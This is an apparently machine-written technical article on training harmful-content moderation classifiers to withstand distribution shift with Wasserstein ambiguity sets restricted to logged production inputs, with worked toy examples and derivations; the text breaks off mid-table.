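# Training harmful-content classifiers against worst-case shift: Wasserstein ambiguity sets restricted by unlabelled production traffic

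## Harmful-content classifiers and the gap between training data and live traffic

A harmful-content classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a piece of text is to break a content policy. Companies that run chatbots and social platforms use these classifiers to block requests, withhold replies or pick out conversations for human review. Engineers train them on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, then run them on production traffic, which is the inputs and outputs of a deployed system. That traffic never quite matches the training examples, and it keeps changing.

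Distributionally robust training is one way to address the mismatch between training data and live traffic. It fits the classifier to the worst case in a set of data distributions, called the ambiguity set, rather than to the training data alone. In the Wasserstein version, the set contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the training data, measured by the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Many of these distributions look nothing like what a real system would receive, and developers can use unlabelled production traffic to exclude them. Researchers have tested this restricted method on general datasets, and others have tested related uses of traffic on moderation systems. No published study appears to have trained a harmful-content classifier with the restricted method itself.

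### What the classifier does and where it sits

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical current design. The model takes a user's request, with or without the assistant's reply, and returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default it flags an item when any score reaches 0.5, but an operator can change that threshold. OpenAI's Moderation API also returns a score per category, but its threshold for flagging is hidden inside the service, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), so operators cannot change it.

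An input classifier checks the request before the language model answers. An output classifier checks the answer, which helps when a harmless-looking request has produced something dangerous. But some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced an older pair of input and output classifiers for Anthropic's Claude models with a single classifier that scores the answer together with the request as the model generates the answer. Human testers found 2 serious bypasses of the new classifier in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. That is about half the rate, though the estimate is rough because testers found only 2 bypasses of the new classifier.

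A third option is a probe, which is a small classifier whose input is the model's activations (the vectors a language model computes anyway while it processes text). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes for Google's models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* because probes add very little computation. Operators also chain these designs. For example, the final system of Cunningham and colleagues runs a probe on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that requires more computation.

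### Two errors and what they cost

A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes a false negative from OLMo-2-7B, which passed the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". The sentence contains no slur, but two other models flagged it. On the same benchmark, the dedicated safety classifiers Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed 34.5% and 50.2% of harmful items, although dedicated classifiers produced fewer false positives than general-purpose models did.

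The harm from each error depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag sends a conversation to a human reviewer, a false positive wastes a few minutes. If it blocks the request, a user loses a legitimate answer. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that one missed request for help with a weapon could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the same policy for cybersecurity as a "safety margin", meaning that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign. By contrast, when Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a threshold for their probes, they weighted false positives on everyday prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

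Counting errors sensibly takes some care when harm is rare. Four numbers matter:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it passes.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches, so it equals one minus the false negative rate.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful.

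Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is close to useless here. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. Take a million prompts at that prevalence, so that 400 are harmful, and compare three invented classifiers:

| Classifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
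|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 99.96% | undefined |
| Sensitive | 1% | 10% | 360 | 9,996 | 99.00% | 3.5% |
| Cautious | 0.05% | 40% | 240 | about 500 | 99.93% | 32% |

A classifier that flags nothing is more accurate than a sensitive one that catches nine in ten harmful prompts, because about 28 of every 29 flags from the sensitive classifier are wrong.

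Each row of the table uses one threshold. To evaluate the scores across all thresholds, one can plot precision against recall as the threshold varies and measure the area under the curve (AUPRC). A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, while random scores have an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, here 0.0004. The abundance of harmless items therefore cannot inflate AUPRC as it inflates accuracy.

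Comparing models at a single threshold can also mislead. Ovalle and colleagues report that their model has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 88.8% on harmful requests, and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, has 88.5%. But when each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, their model catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek's catches 46.6%. Even a 5% limit is loose for a system that blocks users. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial.

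### How training works

Write $x$ for whatever the classifier takes as input (a request, an exchange, a vector of activations) and $y$ for the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The classifier $h_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and turns $x$ into a score between 0 and 1. Given $n$ labelled examples, the standard recipe picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),\qquad \ell(p,y)=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

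Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. The loss $\ell$ is log loss, also known as cross-entropy, which is large for confident mistakes. A harmful item has a loss of 0.11 if its score is 0.9, and 4.6 if its score is 0.01.

With enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising log loss pushes the score for $x$ towards the true probability that an item like $x$ is harmful under the distribution that supplied the training examples. The loss does not take live traffic into account.

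### Three ways for live traffic to differ

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and each kind of shift changes a different factor.

The inputs can change while the right verdict on any given input stays the same. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) state this condition formally as a difference in $P(x)$ between training and deployment, with $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged. For example, a moderation classifier trained only on short prompts may run on a product where users have begun to paste in entire codebases. A request for malware is as harmful at the end of a long prompt as it is alone, but the labelled data contain few or no such prompts, so the training loss barely constrains the classifier's scores on them.

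Prevalence can change while harmful items go on looking like harmful items and harmless ones like harmless ones. Here $P(y)$ moves and $P(x\mid y)$ stays put. Moderation teams create a gap of this sort themselves, because they go looking for harm to label. In the OpenAI data of Markov and colleagues, about 40% of the samples chosen for labelling were undesired in some category, against 3.4% of samples drawn at random from traffic. (The selection also favoured borderline items, so the gap is not purely one of prevalence.)

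When only the prevalence of harmful content changes, Bayes' rule corrects a score by multiplying the odds it implies by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. A score of 0.5 from a classifier trained on data that is 40% harmful then becomes about 0.05 in traffic that is 3.4% harmful. Prevalence also affects how many flags are correct. The sensitive classifier in the table has a precision of 3.5%, but with the same two error rates its precision would be 91% if a tenth of all prompts were harmful.

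Reweighting to correct for the shift can reduce the share of queries a system decides. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that may decline to decide, using a dataset that included queries outside the system's scope. When such queries rose to 30% of traffic, precision fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting brought it back to 0.935, but the system then decided only 45.5% of queries.

Lastly, the policy that defines harm can change, which changes $P(y\mid x)$ even if users send the same content as before. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test of this from 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. After a revision of the rules, 10,000 of the posts have a different label but the same text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules that tell its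 biology classifier what to block, retrained the classifier, and cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Some of that drop presumably comes from the retrained classifier applying the rules better, rather than from the change in policy.

A change in policy is the hardest of these to repair from traffic, and requires fresh labels. As *Available Guardrails* points out, if the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, comparing old inputs with new ones gives no corrective signal.

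### Training for the worst case

An engineer who does not know which shift is coming can prepare for many at once. Distributionally robust training replaces the average over the training examples with the worst average over a set of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) define the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$ as a family of distributions consistent with what is known about the data. They trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

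Suppose, as a toy example, that prompts are either short or long, and 10% of the training prompts are long. Classifier A has an average loss of 0.1 on short prompts and 1.0 on long ones. Classifier B has 0.3 and 0.4. On the training mix, A averages 0.19 and B 0.31, so empirical risk minimisation selects A. Now let the ambiguity set contain every mix with 10% to 50% long prompts. Both classifiers do worst at 50%, where A averages 0.55 and B 0.35, so robust training selects B. If traffic never changes, B's average loss is 0.12 higher than A's, with no benefit. The choice also depends heavily on which distributions the engineer includes. If the set stops at 20% long prompts, robust training selects A (0.28 against 0.32).

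Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, call the inner maximisation an adversary, while Kuhn and colleagues prefer "nature's subproblem". The neutral word "maximiser" is safer in moderation, where real adversaries exist. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists malicious actors among the causes of shift after deployment, so the maximiser is meant to cover what attackers do. But it is a step in a calculation and differs from an attacker in almost every important respect.

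The maximisation uses the classifier's exact parameters to select an entire distribution, labels included, from the ambiguity set that the engineer specified. An attacker wants to get a particular harmful request through, usually has to learn about the classifier by trial and error, and is not restricted to that set.

The maximiser's objective also differs from an attacker's. The maximiser raises average loss in the most efficient way available, and false alarms count as much as misses. In the earlier example, 0.04% of prompts are harmful. If the classifier missed every harmful prompt, giving each a score of 0.01, average loss would rise by less than 0.002. If the score of every harmless prompt rose from 0.001 to 0.01, which no user would notice, average loss would rise by about 0.009. Unless the engineer reweights the loss, a maximiser free to make either change would change the harmless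 prompts, even though this would not help an attacker.

### What unlabelled traffic adds

The maximiser's choice of distributions is worth limiting, and production traffic is an obvious way to limit it. A deployed system constantly receives far more traffic than anyone could label, and this traffic reflects what users are sending now. Labelling is slower and imperfect. Ovalle and colleagues had a panel of language models label their training data, and the panel agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Frogner and colleagues also start from the imbalance between scarce labels and plentiful inputs, and they propose removing from the ambiguity set any distribution whose inputs do not resemble the unlabelled sample.

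Production traffic has no labels showing which items are harmful. It gives direct evidence about the input marginal, the distribution of $x$ alone, and only indirect evidence about anything else. If harmful items still look as they did in training, one can estimate their new prevalence from the classifier's scores. Without an assumption of that kind, one can conclude little from the scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) discusses related work showing that, for probes on models that developers later update, no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can give well-calibrated probabilities after every possible update.

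A visible change in the inputs is also a poor guide to danger. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that one drift monitor's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic unless the monitor was recalibrated on representative traffic. Missing a harmful change is worse than raising a false alarm. *DriftGuard* (2026) observes that in toxicity moderation, a small rise in abuse aimed at one group can matter a great deal while the overall inputs hardly change. The number of blocked items doesn't help either, according to Sandoval and Topcu (2026) in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, because harmful content that the classifier misses passes as ordinary traffic and leaves that number unchanged.

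The guarantee from robust training depends on containment, meaning that the distribution the classifier meets in deployment lies inside the ambiguity set. If it does, the worst-case loss computed in training is an upper bound on the true expected loss. If it does not, Frogner and colleagues warn, the guarantee need not hold. In the toy case, classifier B had a guaranteed expected loss of at most 0.35, but traffic with 70% long prompts would give it an expected loss of 0.37. Removing distributions that look unrealistic in today's traffic tightens the bound, but it also excludes distributions that future traffic might follow. The remaining set may therefore not contain the traffic that actually arrives, including whatever people send once they have learned what the classifier blocks.

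## The Wasserstein ambiguity set and the problem of its size

Measuring the closeness of two distributions by how far probability must move between them suits moderation, because the ambiguity set can then include inputs that nobody has labelled. It also makes the set very large, which is critics' main objection to the method.

### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

Let $z=(x,y)$ be an input together with its label, and let each of the $n$ training examples $z_i$ have probability $1/n$. A transport plan specifies the amount of probability, $\pi(u,i)$, to move from each example $z_i$ to each labelled input $u$. It may split an example's probability among several destinations. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) traces the idea to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 studied how best to carry material from a mine to several building sites. Leonid Kantorovich later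 let each source divide its material among destinations.

The transport cost $c(u,z_i)$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z_i$ to $u$, and the designer chooses it. A common choice adds the distance between the inputs to a fixed charge $\kappa$ for changing the label:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\lVert x-x'\rVert+\kappa\,\mathbf{1}[y\neq y'].$$

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) interprets $\kappa$ as the designer's trust in the training labels. An infinite $\kappa$ rules out label changes.

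The Wasserstein distance between a distribution $Q$ and the training distribution $\hat P$ is the total cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

$$W(Q,\hat P)=\min_{\pi\ge 0}\Big\{\sum_{i}\sum_{u}c(u,z_i)\,\pi(u,i)\;:\;\sum_u\pi(u,i)=\tfrac1n,\ \ \sum_i\pi(u,i)=Q(u)\Big\}.$$

With finitely many destinations this is a linear program, and for continuous distributions the sums become integrals. The ambiguity set is the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ containing all distributions $Q$ with $W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$ the ball contains only the training distribution $\hat P$, and robust training reduces to empirical risk minimisation.

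A result from Chen and Paschalidis helps to interpret the radius. If a share $q$ of traffic starts to come from a new source and the rest stays the same, the distance from the old traffic to the new mixture is $q$ times the distance from the old traffic to the new source. For example, if 5% of prompts came from new users and those prompts were at a distance of 4 from the existing ones, traffic as a whole would move by 0.2. A radius of 0.2 therefore covers either a small change to every prompt or a large change to a few.

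### Replacing the budget with a price

Training has to find the worst distribution in the ball again each time the classifier's parameters change, and the ball contains infinitely many distributions. Duality, a standard technique in optimisation, removes this search. *Semi-supervised Learning Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Blanchet and Kang, 2018) derives the dual for a finite set of destinations, where the derivation takes only elementary steps.

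Write $\ell(u)$ for the classifier's loss on $u$. The maximiser's problem is

$$\max_{\pi\ge0}\ \sum_i\sum_u \ell(u)\,\pi(u,i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_u\pi(u,i)=\tfrac1n\ \text{for each } i,\qquad \sum_i\sum_u c(u,z_i)\,\pi(u,i)\le\varepsilon.$$

The last constraint is a budget that all the examples share. Remove it, and instead deduct a price $\lambda\ge0$ for each unit of transport cost, with a refund of $\lambda\varepsilon$. A plan that respected the budget incurs charges of at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the new total is at least as large as the old one:

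$$\sum_i\sum_u \ell(u)\,\pi(u,i)\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon+\sum_i\sum_u\big[\ell(u)-\lambda c(u,z_i)\big]\pi(u,i).$$

Without a shared budget, the maximiser can deal with each example separately. It does best to send the whole $1/n$ from example $i$ to the destination where $\ell(u)-\lambda c(u,z_i)$ is largest. This gives an upper bound for every price, so the lowest of these bounds is also an upper bound. Linear programming duality guarantees that the lowest bound equals the worst case exactly:

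$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_u\big[\ell(u)-\lambda c(u,z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

In words, the worst case is the radius times a multiplier, plus the average over training examples of the largest value of the loss minus the multiplier times the transport cost. Chen and Paschalidis give the same formula for continuous inputs, provided the loss grows no faster than the transport cost. Kuhn and colleagues prove an upper bound of this kind for some risk measures other than average loss.

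The multiplier $\lambda$ converts distance into loss. For a given $\lambda$, the maximiser moves an example only if the move adds more than $\lambda$ to the loss per unit of distance. If $\lambda$ is too low, the maximiser gains so much from moving examples that the bound is loose. If it is too high, nothing moves, and the term $\lambda\varepsilon$ overstates how much the loss can rise within the radius $\varepsilon$. At the best value, $\lambda$ equals the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as the radius grows.

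Training then becomes a single minimisation over the classifier's parameters and $\lambda$. The only remaining search is for the worst destination for each example, and how hard this is depends on which destinations the designer permits.

### Logistic regression and the weight penalty

For logistic regression, one can solve this last search by hand. The classifier estimates the log-odds of harm as the logit $w^\top x+b$. With $s=+1$ for harmful items and $s=-1$ for harmless ones, the margin $m=s(w^\top x+b)$ is positive when the logit has the correct sign. The log loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. As the margin falls, this loss rises by less than 1 per unit, though the rate approaches 1 for items the classifier gets badly wrong.

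Forbid label changes and let inputs move anywhere. Moving $x$ by a distance $D$ changes the margin by at most $\lVert w\rVert_*D$. Here $\lVert w\rVert_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, meaning the largest change in $w^\top x$ that a move of length 1 can produce. The loss therefore rises by at most $\lVert w\rVert_*D$, and two cases follow:

- If $\lambda\ge\lVert w\rVert_*$, no move is worth its price, and the largest value of loss minus price times cost is simply the example's present loss.
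- If $\lambda<\lVert w\rVert_*$, a long enough move in the worst direction gains almost $\lVert w\rVert_*$ per unit of distance and costs less, so the bound is infinite.

The best price is therefore $\lambda=\lVert w\rVert_*$, which gives

$$\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i)+\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_*.$$

This is ordinary regularised logistic regression, which penalises large weights to discourage overfitting. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues established the equivalence in 2015. The radius is the strength of the penalty, and the transport cost determines its form. If the cost is Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean length of $w$. If the cost is the largest change in any single coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso.

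An engineer who trains a logistic classifier with a weight penalty is thus already training against a Wasserstein ball. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017) showed in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* that, for a broad class of losses, training against a Wasserstein ball is asymptotically equivalent to penalising the norm of the loss's gradient. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) relaxes the assumptions on the loss and the transport cost.

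The equivalence depends on the strong assumption that labels cannot change. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, point out that every distribution in the ball then has exactly the same label shares as the training data, and they call the implied model of the world "counterintuitive". In moderation, the assumption rules out one of the most common shifts, a change in the prevalence of harmful content. For example, a ball around OpenAI's specially selected samples (40% undesired) cannot contain its random traffic (3.4% undesired), however large the radius. An engineer would have to reweight the training data to the right prevalence beforehand or set a finite penalty for changing a label.

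With a finite charge the formula gains one term. Changing the label of an example with margin $m$ raises its log loss by exactly $m$, so the maximiser does this whenever $m>\lambda\kappa$, and the worst case becomes

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\lVert w\rVert_*}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(z_i)+\max(0,\;m_i-\lambda\kappa)\big]\Big\}.$$

### Two prompts on a line

To illustrate these formulas, suppose each prompt is a single number. Half the training probability is on a benign prompt at 0 and half is on a harmful prompt at 2. The classifier's logit is $2(x-1)$, so it scores the benign prompt 0.12 and the harmful one 0.88. The transport cost is $|x-x'|$, labels cannot change, and the radius is 0.2.

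Both prompts have a margin of 2, so the average loss is $\ln(1+e^{-2})=0.127$. The logit changes by 2 per unit of distance, so the loss can increase by at most 2 per unit. With a radius of 0.2, the worst-case average loss is $0.127+0.2\times2=0.527$.

The following changes each use the whole budget of 0.2:

| Change to the training distribution | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Every prompt moves 0.2 towards the other class | 0.184 |
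| All the harmful probability moves 0.4, to 1.6 | 0.195 |
| 1% of the total probability moves 20, from the harmful prompt to −18 | 0.506 |
| 0.1% of the total probability moves 200, from the harmful prompt to −198 | 0.525 |

The first two changes resemble shifts that could really happen. The last two increase the loss far more, because moving a well-classified point adds little loss at first, but further out the log loss rises almost in proportion to distance. Moving less probability further therefore raises the expected loss more. No distribution in the ball attains 0.527, but distributions that move ever smaller amounts of probability ever further come arbitrarily close to it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh et al. (2019) describe the same pattern for linear regression, where a shrinking fraction of one training example moves out towards infinity.

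The value 0.527 comes from harmful prompts like the one at $x = -198$, whose logit of −398 is about two hundred times the benign training prompt's. If $x$ measured how technical a prompt sounds, there might be no text at $x = -198$.

The transport cost of changing a label matters just as much. If label changes are allowed at a cost of 0.5 each, instead of being forbidden, each one adds 2 to an example's loss. That is 4 per unit of cost, more than moving inputs adds. A budget of 0.2 then allows 40% of the labels to change, and the worst-case loss is 0.927.

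### Other ambiguity sets

Engineers can also define the set with an $f$-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same examples. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i q_i\ln(q_i/p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the training weight of example $i$ and $q_i$ its new weight. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an input that is absent from the training data. A Kullback–Leibler ball around the training data therefore contains only reweightings of existing examples. Chen and Paschalidis warn that this restriction may hurt performance on new data. In the two-point example both prompts have the same loss, so no reweighting can raise the average above 0.127.

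Reweighting handles changes in prevalence well. A Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.38 covers a shift from 40% harmful to 3.4% harmful with nothing else changed. But reweighting cannot represent new text, and prompts in live traffic rarely copy a training example. *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) observes that divergences become infinite or reach their maximum when two distributions share no examples, however similar the examples may be. The Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart the distributions are. Some divergences can be extended to allow new examples, but *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) shows that the worst case then adds them only where the loss is highest, regardless of their distance from the training data.

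Group-based sets contain mixtures of a few groups that the engineer names in advance, such as languages or products, with the distribution inside each group held fixed. The earlier example of short and long prompts used such a set. These sets are small and easy to interpret, and they protect well against changes in the groups' proportions. They don't protect against groups the engineer didn't name or changes within a group.

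Per-example adversarial training is closer to the Wasserstein method because it also moves inputs. However, it lets each input move up to a fixed distance, and one example's unused budget cannot go to another. With a limit of 0.2, the worst case in the two-point example is 0.184, the table's first row. The Wasserstein ball limits only the average movement. Kumar and colleagues prefer an average limit because real shifts affect some inputs much more than others. That also seems right for moderation, where most users change nothing and a few rewrite their prompts completely. But an average limit also lets the maximiser move a thousandth of the probability to −198.

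### Why a ball large enough for containment is useless

The case against the plain Wasserstein ball is that it must be very large to contain the true distribution, and that a classifier trained against so large a ball learns nothing.

The first claim holds even when traffic has not shifted. Labelled data are a finite sample, and in many dimensions such a sample lies far from its source distribution in Wasserstein distance. Chen and Paschalidis give the standard result that, for light-tailed data in $d > 2$ dimensions, the radius that contains the true distribution with a given confidence shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of labelled examples. In 30 dimensions, halving the radius takes about a billion times as many examples, and text embeddings have many more dimensions than that. Convergence should be faster for data that lie near a lower-dimensional surface, but the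 right radius is still hard to calculate. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the formulas depend on constants that are conservative and "rarely computable in practice".

The two-point example illustrates the second claim. Suppose training can choose the slope of the logit, with the midpoint still at 1. For slope $w$ the robust objective is $\ln(1+e^{-w})+\varepsilon w$, and the best slope is $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. The harmful prompt then has a score of exactly $1-\varepsilon$ and the benign one a score of $\varepsilon$:

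| Radius | Best slope | Score of harmful prompt | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

At a radius of 0.5 or more, the best response is to ignore the input and give every prompt a score of 0.5. The loss is then $\ln 2=0.693$ on every distribution, so no shift can increase it. Yet the radius must be at least 0.5 to include a shift in which all the harmful prompts move halfway towards the benign one.

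Frogner and colleagues found the same collapse on real data. They trained Wasserstein-robust logistic regression on 20 labelled cases from the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset and varied the radius. The classifier performed best on test data when the radius was about 1% of the distance between the 20 cases and the test distribution. The highest probability it gave either class on any input fell to 0.5 long before the radius reached the full distance.

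They then ran a broader test on binary classification datasets. They sampled up to 1,000 labelled examples from each, computed the smallest radius that contained the full data, and trained at that radius. On all but one dataset, the classifier gave both classes equal probability at every sample size they tried, and the guarantee was no better than that of a coin toss. A larger radius would have made the guarantee worse.

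At moderate radii, low confidence may matter less in moderation than these results suggest, because operators set their own thresholds and a classifier with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 still ranks the two prompts correctly. At the radius needed for containment, however, the classifier gives every item the same score and so cannot rank them.

Other papers describe the same difficulty more generally. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) argues that relaxed versions of the Wasserstein set can include many distributions that are inconsistent with the data, which makes solutions overly conservative. *Harmonizing SAA and DRO* (2025) notes that when samples are small, a small radius may exclude the true distribution, while a large one leads to overly cautious decisions. Other sets do not necessarily perform better, however. In the same paper's experiments, a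 plain Wasserstein model beat a rival approach at every sample size, whichever of its ambiguity sets the rival used.

### What much smaller radii can and cannot cover

Defenders of the method reply that the ball need not contain the true distribution. Chen and Paschalidis describe an alternative by Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy, called robust Wasserstein profile inference. It requires the ball to contain at least one distribution whose best classifier is also best for the true distribution. Many distributions share that classifier, so the nearest of them is usually much closer to the training data than the true distribution is.

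The resulting radius shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ in any number of dimensions. For logistic regression with label changes forbidden, Chen and Paschalidis calculate it by estimating a high quantile of the length of a random Gaussian vector with the same second moments as the inputs, then dividing by $\sqrt N$. For a single input feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the 95% quantile gives a radius of $1.96/\sqrt N$, or about 0.2 with 100 labelled examples and 0.02 with 10,000. By contrast, the same hundredfold increase in data would shrink the containment radius in 30 dimensions by only about 14%.

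Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) report that radii of order $N^{-1/2}$ are asymptotically optimal, even though Wasserstein balls of this size are too small to contain the true distribution with any constant confidence. They also prove a performance bound with a similar square-root rate, provided that the weights are bounded. This is plausible because a linear classifier uses the inputs only through one weighted sum, and estimating the behaviour of that sum takes far fewer samples than estimating the whole high-dimensional distribution.

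This reply largely explains the breast cancer result. The 20 training cases and the test cases came from the same dataset, so they differed only by sampling error, and a radius of 1% of the distance was enough to handle it. On this reading, the experiment shows that containment is a wasteful way to handle sampling error, but not that Wasserstein training doesn't work.

But this reply holds only if the labelled examples are independent draws from the distribution the classifier will meet, and under real shift they are not. As labels accumulate, the training data converge on the old distribution and their distance from live traffic approaches the size of the shift, while the recommended radius keeps shrinking towards zero. In the earlier case, where new users moved traffic by 0.2, the radius from the one-feature recipe happens to match the shift with 100 labelled examples but is only a tenth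 of it with 10,000, so collecting more labels reduces the classifier's protection.

A classifier trained at a small radius keeps some guarantee beyond that radius, because the weight-penalty formula holds at every distance. If the label shares stay fixed, a shift of size $D$ raises the expected loss to at most the average training loss plus $D\lVert w\rVert_*$. But a small radius permits large weights, which make this bound grow faster with $D$. In the two-point example, when traffic moves by 0.2, the bound is 0.799 for the classifier trained at 0.02 and 0.500 for the one trained at 0.2. A classifier that ignores its input has a loss of 0.693, which is better than the first bound. Frogner and colleagues also found, on real datasets, that a classifier trained at one radius did badly on some distributions only slightly outside the ball.

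Tuning the radius does not help if the tuning data are also old. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) lists bootstrap and validation-based rules among the more adaptive ways to choose the radius. When these rules use only labelled data from before the shift, they too measure sampling error and cannot detect a change that is not yet in the labels.

Protecting against a shift therefore requires a radius as large as the shift, and at that size the maximiser uses most of the radius to move probability to inputs like the prompt at −198. No choice of radius excludes that prompt, since even at 0.02 the maximiser can move a ten-thousandth of the probability there. Excluding it requires a limit on where probability can move, separate from the limit on how far it moves on average.

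## Restricting the worst case to inputs seen in traffic

Blanchet and Kang restrict the worst case in this way. Their maximiser can assign probability only to the labelled examples and to inputs from an unlabelled sample, which for a moderation system would be the log of production traffic. It can still move probability a long way, but only to inputs that somebody has sent. This excludes the prompt at −198 unless a user has typed such a prompt.

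They designed the method for semi-supervised learning, where labels are scarce and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, rather than for distribution shift. They argue that real inputs often lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible inputs. The unlabelled sample traces out that surface, so a worst case on those inputs should be more relevant than one on arbitrary points.

### The candidate set

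Suppose there are $n$ labelled examples and $M$ logged inputs. The logged inputs are unlabelled, so the method includes each one twice, once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless". These copies and the labelled examples, which keep only their own labels, form a candidate set $\mathcal C$ with $n+2M$ members. The ambiguity set contains every distribution that lies within the radius $\varepsilon$ and has all its probability on $\mathcal C$.

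For a fixed classifier, the maximiser solves the linear program from the previous section with its destinations limited to $\mathcal C$. The program always has a solution, because leaving every example where it is costs nothing. In the dual, the inner maximum now runs over $\mathcal C$:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{u\in\mathcal C}\big[\ell(u)-\lambda c(u,z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

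Robust logistic regression reduced to a weight penalty because this maximum could be infinite on the plain ball. The maximum is always finite over a finite set, so the restricted method has no such closed form, and training has to search the candidates.

### The two-point example with a log

In the two-point example the classifier's logit is $2(x-1)$, the benign training prompt is at 0, the harmful one is at 2, and the radius is 0.2, with label changes forbidden. Add a log with two inputs, at 0.2 and 1.6. The candidate set now has six members, and the maximiser has four possible moves:

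| Move | Distance | Rise in loss | Rise per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt from 2 to 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.657 | 0.92 |
| Benign prompt from 0 to 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.336 | 0.84 |
| Harmful prompt from 2 to 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.136 | 0.34 |
| Benign prompt from 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.28 |

The maximiser uses its whole budget on the first of these. A budget of 0.2 is enough to move 11% of the total probability a distance of 1.8, which raises the average loss from 0.127 to 0.311. With the plain ball, the worst-case average loss was 0.527.

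The restriction also changes which classifier training selects. If the midpoint stays at 1 and only the slope can vary, the best slopes are as follows:

| Radius | Ambiguity set | Best slope | Score of harmful training prompt | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
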